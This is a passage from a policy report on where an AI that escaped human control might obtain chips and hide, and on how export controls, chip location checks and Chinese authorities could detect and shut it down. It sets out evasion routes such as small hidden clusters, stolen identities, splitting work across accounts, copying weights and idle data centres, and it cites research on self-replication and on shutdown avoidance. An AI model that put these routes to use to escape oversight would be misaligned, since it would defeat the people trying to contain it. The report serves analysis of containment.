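Sixteen A800s, the number in the satellite case, have 1.28 terabytes of memory in the 80-gigabyte version, enough for one copy of a one-terabyte model. A cluster that a commercial satellite company could easily afford would therefore be about the minimum a rogue AI needed.

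War makes a large Iranian data centre a poor investment. *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers, disgruntled US residents send addresses* (Warwick, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Iran's security chief threatened to strike AI data centres if the war with the United States resumed. Iranian drones had already damaged Amazon's data centres in the region in March. Iran must expect its enemies to target its own data centres in return, and a cluster of several thousand Ascends would be difficult to hide from American and Israeli intelligence.

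Iran was also short of electricity before the fighting. In the summers of 2024 and 2025 the authorities cut power to factories and closed offices to save electricity. The war is unlikely to have eased the shortage. A large cluster would need tens of megawatts around the clock, which the government would have to take from homes and industry.

A small installation would face neither problem. Sixteen Ascends would draw roughly as much power as eleven bitcoin-mining machines. Iranian officials have spent years trying to find unlicensed miners, who hide far larger numbers of machines in warehouses, farms and even mosques. If officials can't find all of those, they could easily miss one rack of accelerators.

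Getting chips into Iran has probably become harder. The United Arab Emirates, long the main transit point for Iranian imports, had ended trade and financial dealings with Iran by August 2026, according to a headline in Vedomosti. Chinese sellers could ship directly or through Central Asia and Pakistan, but they would still need a way to get paid, and few international banks will handle Iranian money.

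### The ZTE and Huawei cases

Two earlier cases show how Chinese technology companies weighed business in Iran against the risk of American punishment. In the first, ZTE, which makes phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to sending about $32 million of American-made equipment to Iran without licences. It agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was suspended. ZTE had paused the shipments after press reports exposed them in 2012, then resumed them in 2013 while still under American investigation.

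In April 2018 the US Commerce Department concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and it stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then announced that he was working with President Xi Jinping to save the company. The department replaced the ban with a further fine of $1 billion, which brought ZTE's total fines to nearly 60 times the value of the goods. ZTE also had to put $400 million in escrow, replace its management and accept American compliance monitors.

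The Huawei case became public in December 2018, when Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the company's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States. Prosecutors accused Huawei of doing business in Iran through Skycom, a Hong Kong company that it secretly controlled, and of deceiving banks about this. Meng spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver before going home in September 2021, after admitting that she had made untrue statements to a bank. Prosecutors dropped the charges against her in 2022. Huawei pleaded not guilty, and in July 2025 an American judge refused to dismiss most of the charges against it.

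ZTE and Huawei both did business in Iran when they had a great deal to lose. ZTE could not make its products without American parts, and Huawei was the world's largest supplier of network equipment. The prospect of punishment evidently did not deter them at first. Investigators needed years to build their cases, and ZTE pleaded guilty seven years after its first illegal shipments in 2010. If accelerator shipments took as long to discover, a rogue AI could have been using the chips for most of their working life.

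American threats would have less effect on Huawei now. The ban on ZTE was devastating because ZTE needed American suppliers, but Huawei, which the United States has already cut off from TSMC, relies on Chinese factories to make the Ascend 950.

Huawei is trying to sell Ascend chips to Egypt and Malaysia, whose governments also want good relations with Washington. Proof that it had sold accelerators to Iran would give American diplomats a powerful argument against Huawei whenever it bid for such contracts, and could put foreign banks and customers at risk. The Iranian market is too small to be worth these risks, unless the Chinese government asked Huawei to sell there. Resellers have much less to lose, so they are the more likely source of the few dozen chips that would be enough for a haven.

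### North Korea and Belarus

North Korea can afford accelerators if it can find a seller. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That is twice what all of Russia spent on accelerators that year. But a 2017 United Nations resolution, which China voted for, bans all countries from selling North Korea electrical equipment and machinery, including computers. Chinese companies have broken such rules before. When ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted making 283 shipments of controlled goods to North Korea.

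Belarus matters more as a route to Russia than as a buyer. Taiwan's 2022 ban on selling modern chips to Russia also covers Belarus, according to a source that The Russia Program cites. The two countries belong to the same customs union, so goods that arrive in Minsk can continue to Moscow with little inspection. A Chinese company that did not want a Russian name on its invoices could sell to a Belarusian distributor. Ascend chips on sale in Minsk would probably be available in Russia soon afterwards.

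### Which countries are likeliest to get the chips

Russia is the most likely of the four to obtain Ascend chips in large numbers. Iran is second but much less likely, and the order of the two states below it is a guess.

| Rank | Country | Money | Electricity | Skills | Claim on Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | About $743 million a year already spent on accelerators | Ample, but large sites are scarce near the main cities | Companies build and adapt language models | Close partner, with a joint declaration on AI |
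| 2 | Iran | Limited by war and sanctions | Short before the war | Engineers, but little known AI hardware | Sells most of its oil to China |
| 3 | Belarus | Small | Ample since its nuclear plant opened | A software industry, weakened by emigration | Friendly, but of minor importance |
| 4 | North Korea | Stolen cryptocurrency | Very short | Skilled hackers | Treaty ally, but under a UN ban that China supported |

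Russia is the sanctioned state best placed to get Chinese accelerators, because it has the money, the engineers and a stronger political position than Iran. The declaration that Putin and Xi signed in May called for closer cooperation on AI. It did not promise chips, but Beijing would find it awkward to refuse a modest request from Sberbank for years while Huawei was supplying Egypt or Malaysia.

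A rogue AI would need an internet connection as well as hardware to act in the world, so the country that buys the most chips would not necessarily make the best haven. North Korea has very few internet links to other countries, and its government watches them closely. Iran cut itself off from the global internet almost completely during the fighting in June 2025, which would have cut off an AI running there. Russia restricts its internet too, but its companies still exchange large amounts of data with the rest of the world.

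Russian institutions may also be slow to believe a foreign warning. On the day Vesti published Frolov's interview, it also reported Sberbank's view that Americans exaggerate how far AI systems go beyond their tasks. Sberbank might therefore dismiss an American request to search its data centres for an escaped AI.

Several developments could change the ranking. If the war in Ukraine ended and the United States lifted its restrictions, Russian companies would probably go back to buying Nvidia openly, leaving Russia with more accelerators but fewer Chinese ones. A lasting peace in the Gulf could move Iran up, especially if Chinese companies helped rebuild its power stations and telephone networks and offered computing along with them. Lower prices would help the poorer buyers most, but prices are unlikely to fall while Chinese customers are still waiting for chips. The clearest sign of change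 would be a Russian company putting several thousand Ascends into service with Huawei's support, because it would show that neither the shortage in China nor the threat of American sanctions was enough to stop a sale.

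## Export rules and the control China keeps after a sale

American export law can apply to a chip that a Chinese company designs, a Chinese factory makes and a Malaysian ministry buys, because American technology was used to make it. Everyone who handles the chip afterwards, including banks and repair companies, then faces legal risk. China's own rules restrict transfers of technology but mostly don't restrict finished accelerators. Neither country can use its rules to switch off a chip that a haven already has, so it matters a lot whether China sells hardware or only rents it out.

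### How American law reaches an Ascend

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, keeps a register of foreign companies called the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything that falls under American export rules. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. The listing does not forbid anyone to buy from Huawei, so on its own it would not stop a foreign government from ordering Ascend chips.

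The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made outside the United States. If a designer uses certain American software, or a factory uses equipment derived from American technology, the resulting chip can fall under American rules even if it never enters the country. The United States used this rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

In May 2025 BIS applied both measures to the Ascend. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) describes three points at which the makers of an advanced Chinese accelerator probably needed an American licence:

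1. The designer sends its design files to the factory.
2. The factory sends the finished chip back to the designer or seller.
3. A listed company such as Huawei takes part in the transaction.

If nobody obtained the licences, the chip's production broke American law. General Prohibition 10 then forbids anyone who knows of the violation from selling, buying, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing the chip.

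BIS named the 910B, 910C and 910D but applied the same presumption to all Chinese chips above certain performance thresholds. The main threshold is a score of 4,800. BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a 950DT would score about half that, so the presumption also covers the 950DT.

The guidance makes it harder for a buyer to escape liability by claiming not to know about the violation. Lichtenbaum (2025) explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that BIS notified people and companies everywhere that the chips were probably illegal. BIS also told buyers to confirm with the supplier that the licences existed, which few Ascend resellers could do. The only people it promised not to pursue were those who obtain a chip solely to test it or take it apart.

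BIS's first announcement referred to the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world". Lim reports that BIS soon removed those words and said it was only alerting industry to the risks. But the guidance itself did not change, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, so a foreign buyer faces the same legal risk as before.

China's commerce ministry responded by threatening legal consequences for any organisation that helped carry out the American measures. A Malaysian bank with business in both countries could therefore face American penalties for financing a purchase of Ascend chips and Chinese penalties for refusing.

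### What the penalties can do

Secondary sanctions depend on who the buyer is. Under an order that President Biden signed in December 2023, the Treasury can cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handle significant transactions for Russia's war industry. In June 2024 the Treasury extended this threat to dealings with many other sanctioned Russian organisations, including Sberbank. A Chinese bank that processed Sberbank's payment for Ascends would risk being cut off even if the chips were made without American tools.

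| Measure | Effect on Huawei | Effect on its banks | Effect on its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Has already lost most American suppliers | Little direct effect | Can still buy, but BIS could list them too |
| Foreign direct product rule | Has already lost TSMC | Little direct effect | May need an American licence to resell the chips abroad |
| General Prohibition 10 | Penalties are hard to enforce inside China | Fines or loss of export privileges for financing a sale | Fines, prison or loss of access to American goods |
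| Secondary sanctions | The Treasury could block its dollar payments | Loss of accounts at American banks | Russian and Iranian buyers are mostly under sanctions already |

American threats work best on customers that want to keep buying American technology, such as Telekom Malaysia and the Egyptian government. Sberbank lost legal access to that technology years ago, so it has less to lose. The law is therefore a stronger deterrent in countries that are less likely to become havens for rogue AI.

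In Russia and Iran, the law has to be enforced through intermediaries. The law firm Freshfields reads General Prohibition 10 as covering indirect involvement in a transaction, and according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, service providers as well as users could face American penalties. A company in Dubai that repaired diverted Ascend chips, or a freight company that carried them, would risk penalties that no longer matter much to Huawei. But a small reseller could avoid them by closing and reopening under another name.

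The American legal claim over the chips will also weaken as Chinese factories replace American equipment and software. BIS can now presume a violation because almost every advanced factory depends on American technology. If SMIC and Huawei end that dependence, the United States will be left mainly with the threat of secondary sanctions.

Washington has also shown that it will trade enforcement for concessions on other issues. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which could have covered some subsidiaries that sell or ship chips. BIS suspended the change in November 2025, until 9 November 2026, after China agreed to suspend new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

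### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese laboratories have been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. BIS already required a licence to supply such chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it operates, and BIS (2026) repeated this in guidance on 31 May. The requirement did not cover chips that a company from another country owned and rented to a Chinese customer.

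The new rule narrows this gap. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that the rule is meant to stop China from using overseas data centres to reach American technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains that the rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centre owners therefore have to choose between their Chinese customers and an easy supply of Nvidia chips.

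The rule could keep more Ascends in China by adding to demand there. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026). One Nvidia B300 has about the arithmetic performance of five Huawei 950DTs, so a laboratory that lost 10,000 rented B300s would need about 50,000 of the Huawei chips to replace them. That is nearly a sixth of the 950DTs Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

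This probably wouldn't stop exports, because a longer queue at home doesn't remove the political reasons for sending a few thousand chips to Egypt. The rule may even push some Ascends abroad. A data centre operator in Malaysia that wants to keep its Chinese customers now has a reason to install chips that need no American export licence, although it would still risk violating General Prohibition 10.

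Beijing could also ease part of the shortage. In January 2026, the United States began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, under conditions described in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. If Beijing let in the H200s held up in Hong Kong, Chinese companies could replace much of what they lost abroad.

The rule will probably make Huawei more reluctant to export tens of thousands of chips in the next year or two, but it will make much less difference to a shipment of a few hundred. Huawei's prices were already rising steeply in September, so only a further rise after November would suggest that the rule added much to demand.

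### What China's own rules cover

On 16 October 2026, China announced plans for controls on 23 AI technologies that would still let foreigners use Chinese AI over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese officials had been discussing tighter limits for months. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about the country's most advanced models.

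Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), from the commerce and science ministries, would add technologies for large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing to a catalogue that already restricts many others. The ministries took public comments until 15 November, but required exporters to start registering at once if they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or pass control of it to a foreign owner. Registration includes the recipient's identity, the country and the intended use.

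The proposed controls do not cover finished accelerators. In answers published in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that the controls would not apply to products made with the listed technologies. The omission looks deliberate, because the ministries extended the solar power controls to key manufacturing equipment but did nothing similar for AI.

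The draft does restrict relatively advanced chip designs, such as those for processes of 14 nanometres or below, according to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. Huawei could not freely sell the blueprints of an Ascend chip to a foreign company, but it could still sell the chip. The restriction protects China's industry from foreign competitors but does not keep computing power out of a haven.

Large clusters are a partial exception. According to 荣, a Chinese company would need a licence to export the complete hardware and software of a computing centre with 10,000 or more accelerators, or to hand over the source code that manages such a centre. Huawei's bid in Egypt was far below that size. A customer could also stay under the threshold by buying 26 of Huawei's 384-chip systems, which contain 9,984 chips in total. The licence requirement might slow the construction of a site that could train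 large models, but it would not affect a purchase of sixteen chips, which are enough to run a large model.

The controls on models have a similar gap. China would restrict the transfer of models with at least two trillion parameters, but not models that anyone can already download. Kimi K3.1 Pro is above the limit but would be exempt, so a rogue AI in Russia could use it without any Chinese company exporting anything new.

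Beijing seems to prefer that Chinese companies keep control of the machines. A company that builds and operates its own computing centre abroad would automatically receive a permit for the technology it takes there, almost as soon as it files, according to 新华网's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Foreigners who use a Chinese model through an app or an online connection would need no permit. The commerce ministry said one of its reasons was to keep AI under human control, and supply through Chinese operators fits that aim better than selling chips on their own.

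The registration system has not delayed business so far. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the catalogue is one of three main Chinese control lists. The other two cover goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. China could still restrict accelerators by adding Huawei's Ascend chips to one of those two lists, or by telling Huawei not to sell to a particular country.

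### What China could do after delivery

The Chinese authorities would have the most control if a rogue AI only rented computing power in China, and the least if it used cards from a reseller.

| Form of supply | Who holds the chips | What China could do | How soon it would take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a model in China | A Chinese company in China | Close the account | At once |
| A rented cluster in China | A Chinese company in China | Stop the work and preserve the files | At once |
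| A Chinese-run data centre in the haven | A Chinese company on foreign soil | Shut down the machines remotely | Within hours, unless the host intervenes |
| A complete system with support | The buyer | Withdraw engineers, updates and parts | Over months or years |
| Cards from a reseller | The buyer, perhaps unidentified | Refuse further deliveries | Over years, if at all |

Even in the best case, someone has to work out which account belongs to the rogue AI. The AI could rent under a stolen identity, split its work among several customers' accounts and copy its weights elsewhere before the operator noticed. Closing the accounts would cut it off from that hardware but wouldn't destroy the other copies. The operator would still have payment records and could preserve the files for investigators, whereas selling a card for cash would leave much less evidence.

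The operator of a Chinese-run data centre inside the haven could cut power to the machines or lock out their users remotely from Beijing, but the host government could disconnect the site from China and have local engineers reinstall the software. Russia took control of Danone's and Carlsberg's local businesses in 2023, so foreign ownership alone would not stop it from seizing a data centre. Seizing Huawei's property would harm Russia much more, however, because Russia depends on China for most of its advanced chips.

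China's strongest tool after a sale is probably the technical support that large systems need. A buyer without Huawei's engineers might struggle to keep a 384-chip system working as one computer. A single eight-card server is much easier to maintain. If a tenth of the remaining cards failed each year, a haven that started with 32 cards could keep 16 running for more than six years without new deliveries.

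Withholding software would do less damage, because a model that runs on an Ascend today will still run on it next year with the same software. New models may need new code, but Huawei said in 2025 that it would open much of its CANN software to the public, and engineers could adapt DeepSeek's published code. A rogue AI skilled at programming might write its own fixes.

### Location checks and remote shutdown

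A location check would let Huawei notice that chips sold to Egypt had moved to Russia. In the simplest version, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long the chip takes to return a code that only it can produce. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. A chip that replied to a server in Cairo within 10 milliseconds would be less than 1,000 kilometres away and could not be in Russia or Iran.

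This only works if the chip holds a secret key that its owner can't copy and the owner lets the chip respond. A slow connection could also cause a long delay. A missing response would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show where the chip had gone.

Remote shutdown has a similar weakness, because a chip's owner can block the shutdown order by disconnecting the chip from the network. A more reliable design would make the chip stop unless it regularly received a new licence from its maker. The maker could then disable a chip by withholding the licence, even if it couldn't find or reach the chip. But honest customers would also depend on the maker and its government to keep their chips running.

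Huawei has announced neither location checks nor a remote shutdown for its Ascend chips. Owners can manage Huawei servers and switch them off over a network, as with most data centre equipment, but this does not give Huawei control. American officials have long suspected that Huawei has hidden access to its telecom equipment, which the company denies. A hidden off switch in Ascend chips would be useful against a rogue AI, but other governments could not rely on it, and China would probably ruin Huawei's foreign sales if it used the switch even once.

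Beijing has objected to the same features in American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged security risks of its H20, after members of the US Congress proposed mandatory location tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, called the H20 unsafe and suggested that a back door could allow remote shutdown. The same account explained the Chinese export proposals to the public in October 2026.

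This history makes it awkward for China to demand such features in Ascends. Part of Huawei's appeal abroad is that Washington can't switch its chips off, and a buyer would gain little by letting Beijing do it instead. Chinese officials could argue that a check the customer agrees to is different from a hidden one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had taken this approach, building optional software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. But a customer who meant to divert chips would leave such software off, so an optional check would help mainly with buyers already willing to cooperate.

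### Whether supply gives Beijing influence over a haven

One argument that Chinese supply would bring influence is that the buyer would depend on Huawei for parts and newer chips. Beijing could refuse further deliveries unless the buyer allowed a search of a particular data centre. Huawei's support staff might also know how much work the machines are doing, which a foreign intelligence service would find difficult to learn. Beijing would have neither this leverage nor this information if it didn't supply the haven.

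However, installed chips keep running without the seller's support. Nvidia ended its business in Russia in 2022, but Russian companies still use its chips and buy more through resellers. Owners of Huawei's Ascend chips would miss the maker's help more than Nvidia's customers do, but mainly when training new models.

After a sale, Beijing's influence would mostly be over the host government rather than the chips themselves. Sberbank can run its existing chips for years and still care a great deal about getting the next 10,000. A government that could lose future shipments might shut down the rogue AI itself, if it knew about the AI and could reach it. Beijing's threat to withhold chips would be stronger if the United States had closed the smuggling routes for Nvidia chips.

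If China refused to deliver parts, the effects would take months to appear, and a capable rogue AI could use that time to earn money, copy itself to another country or make itself useful to the officials deciding its fate. Threatening an embargo might work faster, but only on officials who believed both the warning about the AI and the threat.

Chinese influence would also be weakest over the smallest installations. If a reseller sold 32 Ascends to an unknown company in Minsk, Beijing would not know whom to threaten, and the Belarusian government might not know where to look. Renting out computing power avoids this problem because the operator keeps the chips. A rule that let Chinese companies rent out Ascends freely but required a licence for each sale would give Beijing far more control than the October draft, which does not restrict sales of finished chips.

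## Whether China would shut down a rogue AI on its own territory

The Chinese government would almost certainly shut down a rogue AI that it found attacking Chinese networks. It has broad power over the country's telecom companies, cloud providers and electricity grid, and its leaders do not tolerate rivals for control. The government is much less certain to find a small copy that kept quiet. The people best placed to notice one might have reasons to hide it, and some officials might want to keep a very capable system rather than destroy it.

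### Why Beijing would want to act

The Communist Party depends on controlling what people in China read and say, and a rogue AI could publish anything. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen called this a direct threat to the country's "political, institutional and ideological security". A rogue AI could do the same with no person behind it for the police to arrest. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the Party fears, among other things, that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's control.

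At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He also called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically.

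Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders necessarily mean the same thing by "loss of control" as AI safety researchers, who mean that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. "Control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. The ambiguity would matter little if a rogue AI were breaking into networks, because that would be a loss of control in every sense. It could matter more if the AI paid its bills and broke no censorship rules, and the only problem was that it had no owner.

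Chinese models have also become good enough to worry about, so the first rogue AI in China could be a Chinese one. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in the same forum that officials saw dangers within the models as distant while Chinese laboratories lagged, and have paid more attention as the gap has closed. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment in August 2026.

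The Chinese government can act quickly. State-owned companies run the main telecom networks and the electricity grid, and the Cybersecurity Law lets the government restrict communications in a particular region during a serious threat to public order. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the government cut off most internet access for more than 20 million people for about ten months, so it is unlikely to hesitate to shut down one data centre.

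China has also restricted AI software without waiting for a disaster. The AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. Central regulators soon restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). China's computer emergency response centre warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand its users and delete their emails. But the regulators knew the program's name and roughly who was using it, which they might not know about a rogue AI.

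### What the rules require

China still had no comprehensive AI law on 4 November 2026, although its planning agency had just promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The relevant duties are spread across several documents, and the ones with the least legal force contain the most specific language on loss of control.

| Document | Content that bears on a rogue AI | Legal force |
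|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Security assessment and registration for many public AI services | Binding on providers |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | "Artificial intelligence security" on a list of areas for "mass monitoring and prevention" | Instructions to government bodies |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended October 2025 | Risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight for AI; no mention of loss of control by name | Binding, but this part is a general policy statement |
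| Incident-reporting measures, November 2025 | Reports of serious cybersecurity incidents within hours | Binding on network operators |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | "Circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations" | Not binding |
| Emergency guide for generative AI, September 2025 | Ten types of incident, four levels of severity and four stages of response | Not binding |
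| Guidelines for AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" as a security risk; developers should be able to detect and block improper behaviour | Official guidelines |

The governance framework comes closest to describing a rogue AI. The first version, from 2024, says it cannot be ruled out that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version adds that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and makes preventing loss of control a governing principle. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" and listed humanity's long-term survival among the things it should protect, according to China Daily (2025).

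The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that oversaw the framework, calls it a technical document, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Companies can legally leave out a circuit breaker. That could change. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Ten days after the framework came out, the committee behind it began recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

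The emergency guide would do little against an AI that avoided attention. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) explains that severity depends on the importance of the affected services and data and on the size of business losses. A rogue AI that used a few idle servers and damaged nothing might therefore rank as a minor incident, even if it was very dangerous.

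The incident-reporting measures have a similar gap. An ordinary company must tell the provincial internet regulator about a serious incident within four hours, but the measures define seriousness mainly by the harm done. Zhang and colleagues also point out that most of China's AI rules deal with content and conventional security. The rules are written for AI that a known company provides. A rogue AI has no provider, so in practice whoever owns the computer would have the duty to report.

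### Chinese research on the danger

Researchers in China found that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could create a separate working copy of themselves without human help (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). These included a model with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. As models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, the success rate rose from 10% to 70%.

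The group, based at Fudan University in Shanghai, also saw a few systems copy themselves without explicit instructions after they learned that people planned to shut them down. In the main tests, however, the researchers had asked for a copy, so the 11 successes are evidence of ability but give little indication of how often a system would try. All the models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the ability is nearly two years old. A search limited to large clusters could miss the smallest copies, although a model that fits on a personal computer is also much less capable.

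The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has found related behaviour in newer models. Hu Naying, a safety official there, writes in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that some leading models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under particular test conditions. Hu does not think this proves a general loss of control. But according to the article, China's methods for monitoring AI after deployment still need work, and an agent's abnormal actions can be hidden among many normal ones.

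In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a voluntary framework for managing the most severe AI risks. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. The thresholds cover loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test their models before release, but a Concordia survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of thirteen developers had published results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication without publishing the findings.

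Beijing should be aware of the danger, because China's own experts have described it in detail. China's five-year plan to 2030 also calls for safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable. Officials with this view would expect a shutdown to succeed, and might invest too little in finding a system that resists it.

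### Reasons to doubt that the state would find it

The Chinese government may not know about some of the accelerators in China. Buyers of smuggled Nvidia chips have good reasons to keep their purchases out of any record that American investigators might see. Chinese officials may have lost track of these chips too, but this is conjecture, and nobody has published an estimate of how many they don't know about.

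The best comparison is bitcoin mining, which also uses large numbers of specialised machines. China banned it in 2021, and researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that the country's share of world mining fell to zero that July but was above 20% by September. The researchers thought that many miners had probably never stopped and had hidden their locations for a while. The government would search harder for a rogue AI than for the remaining miners, but the miners were much easier to find because they used far more electricity.

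Underused data centres would give a rogue AI places to hide. Local governments built many of them during the AI boom of 2023 and 2024. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. Much of it has probably come into use because of the chip shortage in 2026. Some older sites may still have idle machines and few skilled staff, but any estimate of how many would be a guess.

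Local officials might also hide a problem from Beijing. Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, protected a bitcoin-mining company that ran about 160,000 machines and used roughly a tenth of the city's electricity. According to Chinese court reports, Xiao had officials falsify statistics and reclassify the electricity use to conceal the mining. The arrangement lasted for years, and in 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power.

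Officials also hide bad news when they have taken no bribes. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new respiratory illness, which turned out to be COVID-19. There is no documented case of a Chinese official concealing a rogue AI. But a mayor would also fear punishment if the operators of the city's showpiece data centre lost control of its servers, and the harsh sentences that deter misconduct also make officials less willing to report problems honestly.

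A civilian regulator could probably not inspect military computers, because the Cybersecurity Law leaves the security of military networks to the Central Military Commission. How the armed forces would respond to a rogue AI is unknown. Strict isolation from the internet might keep one out, but if one got in, the civilian agencies responsible for warning the public might never hear of it.

### The temptation to keep it

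Some Chinese officials might want to capture a rogue AI rather than shut it down. Chen's article calls AI a "strategic battleground" among major powers, and China has trouble getting the chips to train its own leading models, whereas a rogue AI would already be trained. If it were a copy of an unreleased American model, its weights would be very valuable to Chinese laboratories. Officials would have little reason to keep a copy of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its weights are already public.

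China could shut the AI down and still keep a copy. Investigators could stop every running copy, preserve a disk with the weights and hand it to a state laboratory. They would have a legitimate reason to, since the disk might show how the AI escaped and where else it had gone. The danger would then depend on how well the laboratory isolated the weights and whether anyone later ran them. Leaving the AI running to watch or use it would be much worse, because it would have time to copy itself again.

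China might try to capture a rogue AI instead of shutting it down, but this is an inference from its rivalry with the United States, and no public document shows such a plan. Other governments would be tempted too. The Party distrusts anything it doesn't control, so it would probably shut the system down if it had already done visible harm. The risk of an attempted capture is greatest if the system is capable and has harmed only foreigners, or nobody.

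### China's capacity to locate, stop and contain

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists what governments would need to halt dangerous AI and rates how close most of the ordinary tools are to being ready. Its emergency measures include finding the hardware, shutting it down and preventing further spread. China's ability varies widely across these three.

China should be able to find its large clusters easily. It could track shipments through manufacturers and inspect data centres without new technology. Huawei makes most Chinese accelerators, so its sales records would cover much of the domestic stock, but they would miss smuggled Nvidia chips and resold cards. Accelerators that securely report their own location would help track resold cards, but no working prototype exists yet.

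Even if the authorities know where the chips are, they may not know what the chips are running. Zhang and colleagues say that Chinese authorities and computing companies could watch for signs that a rogue AI is copying itself, but the binding rules do not require this. Chen's call for an AI security supervision platform suggests that the ministry also considers current monitoring inadequate.

Emergency shutdown is China's strongest area. If the AI were confined to data centres, the Chinese state could order the building's owner, the network operator or the electricity company to cut it off. For an AI that has spread to personal computers, the paper suggests only drastic measures that need more research, such as cutting off parts of the grid. China might be more willing than most governments to do this, but the power cuts would still harm hospitals, factories and homes, and copies of the AI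 on switched-off computers would survive.

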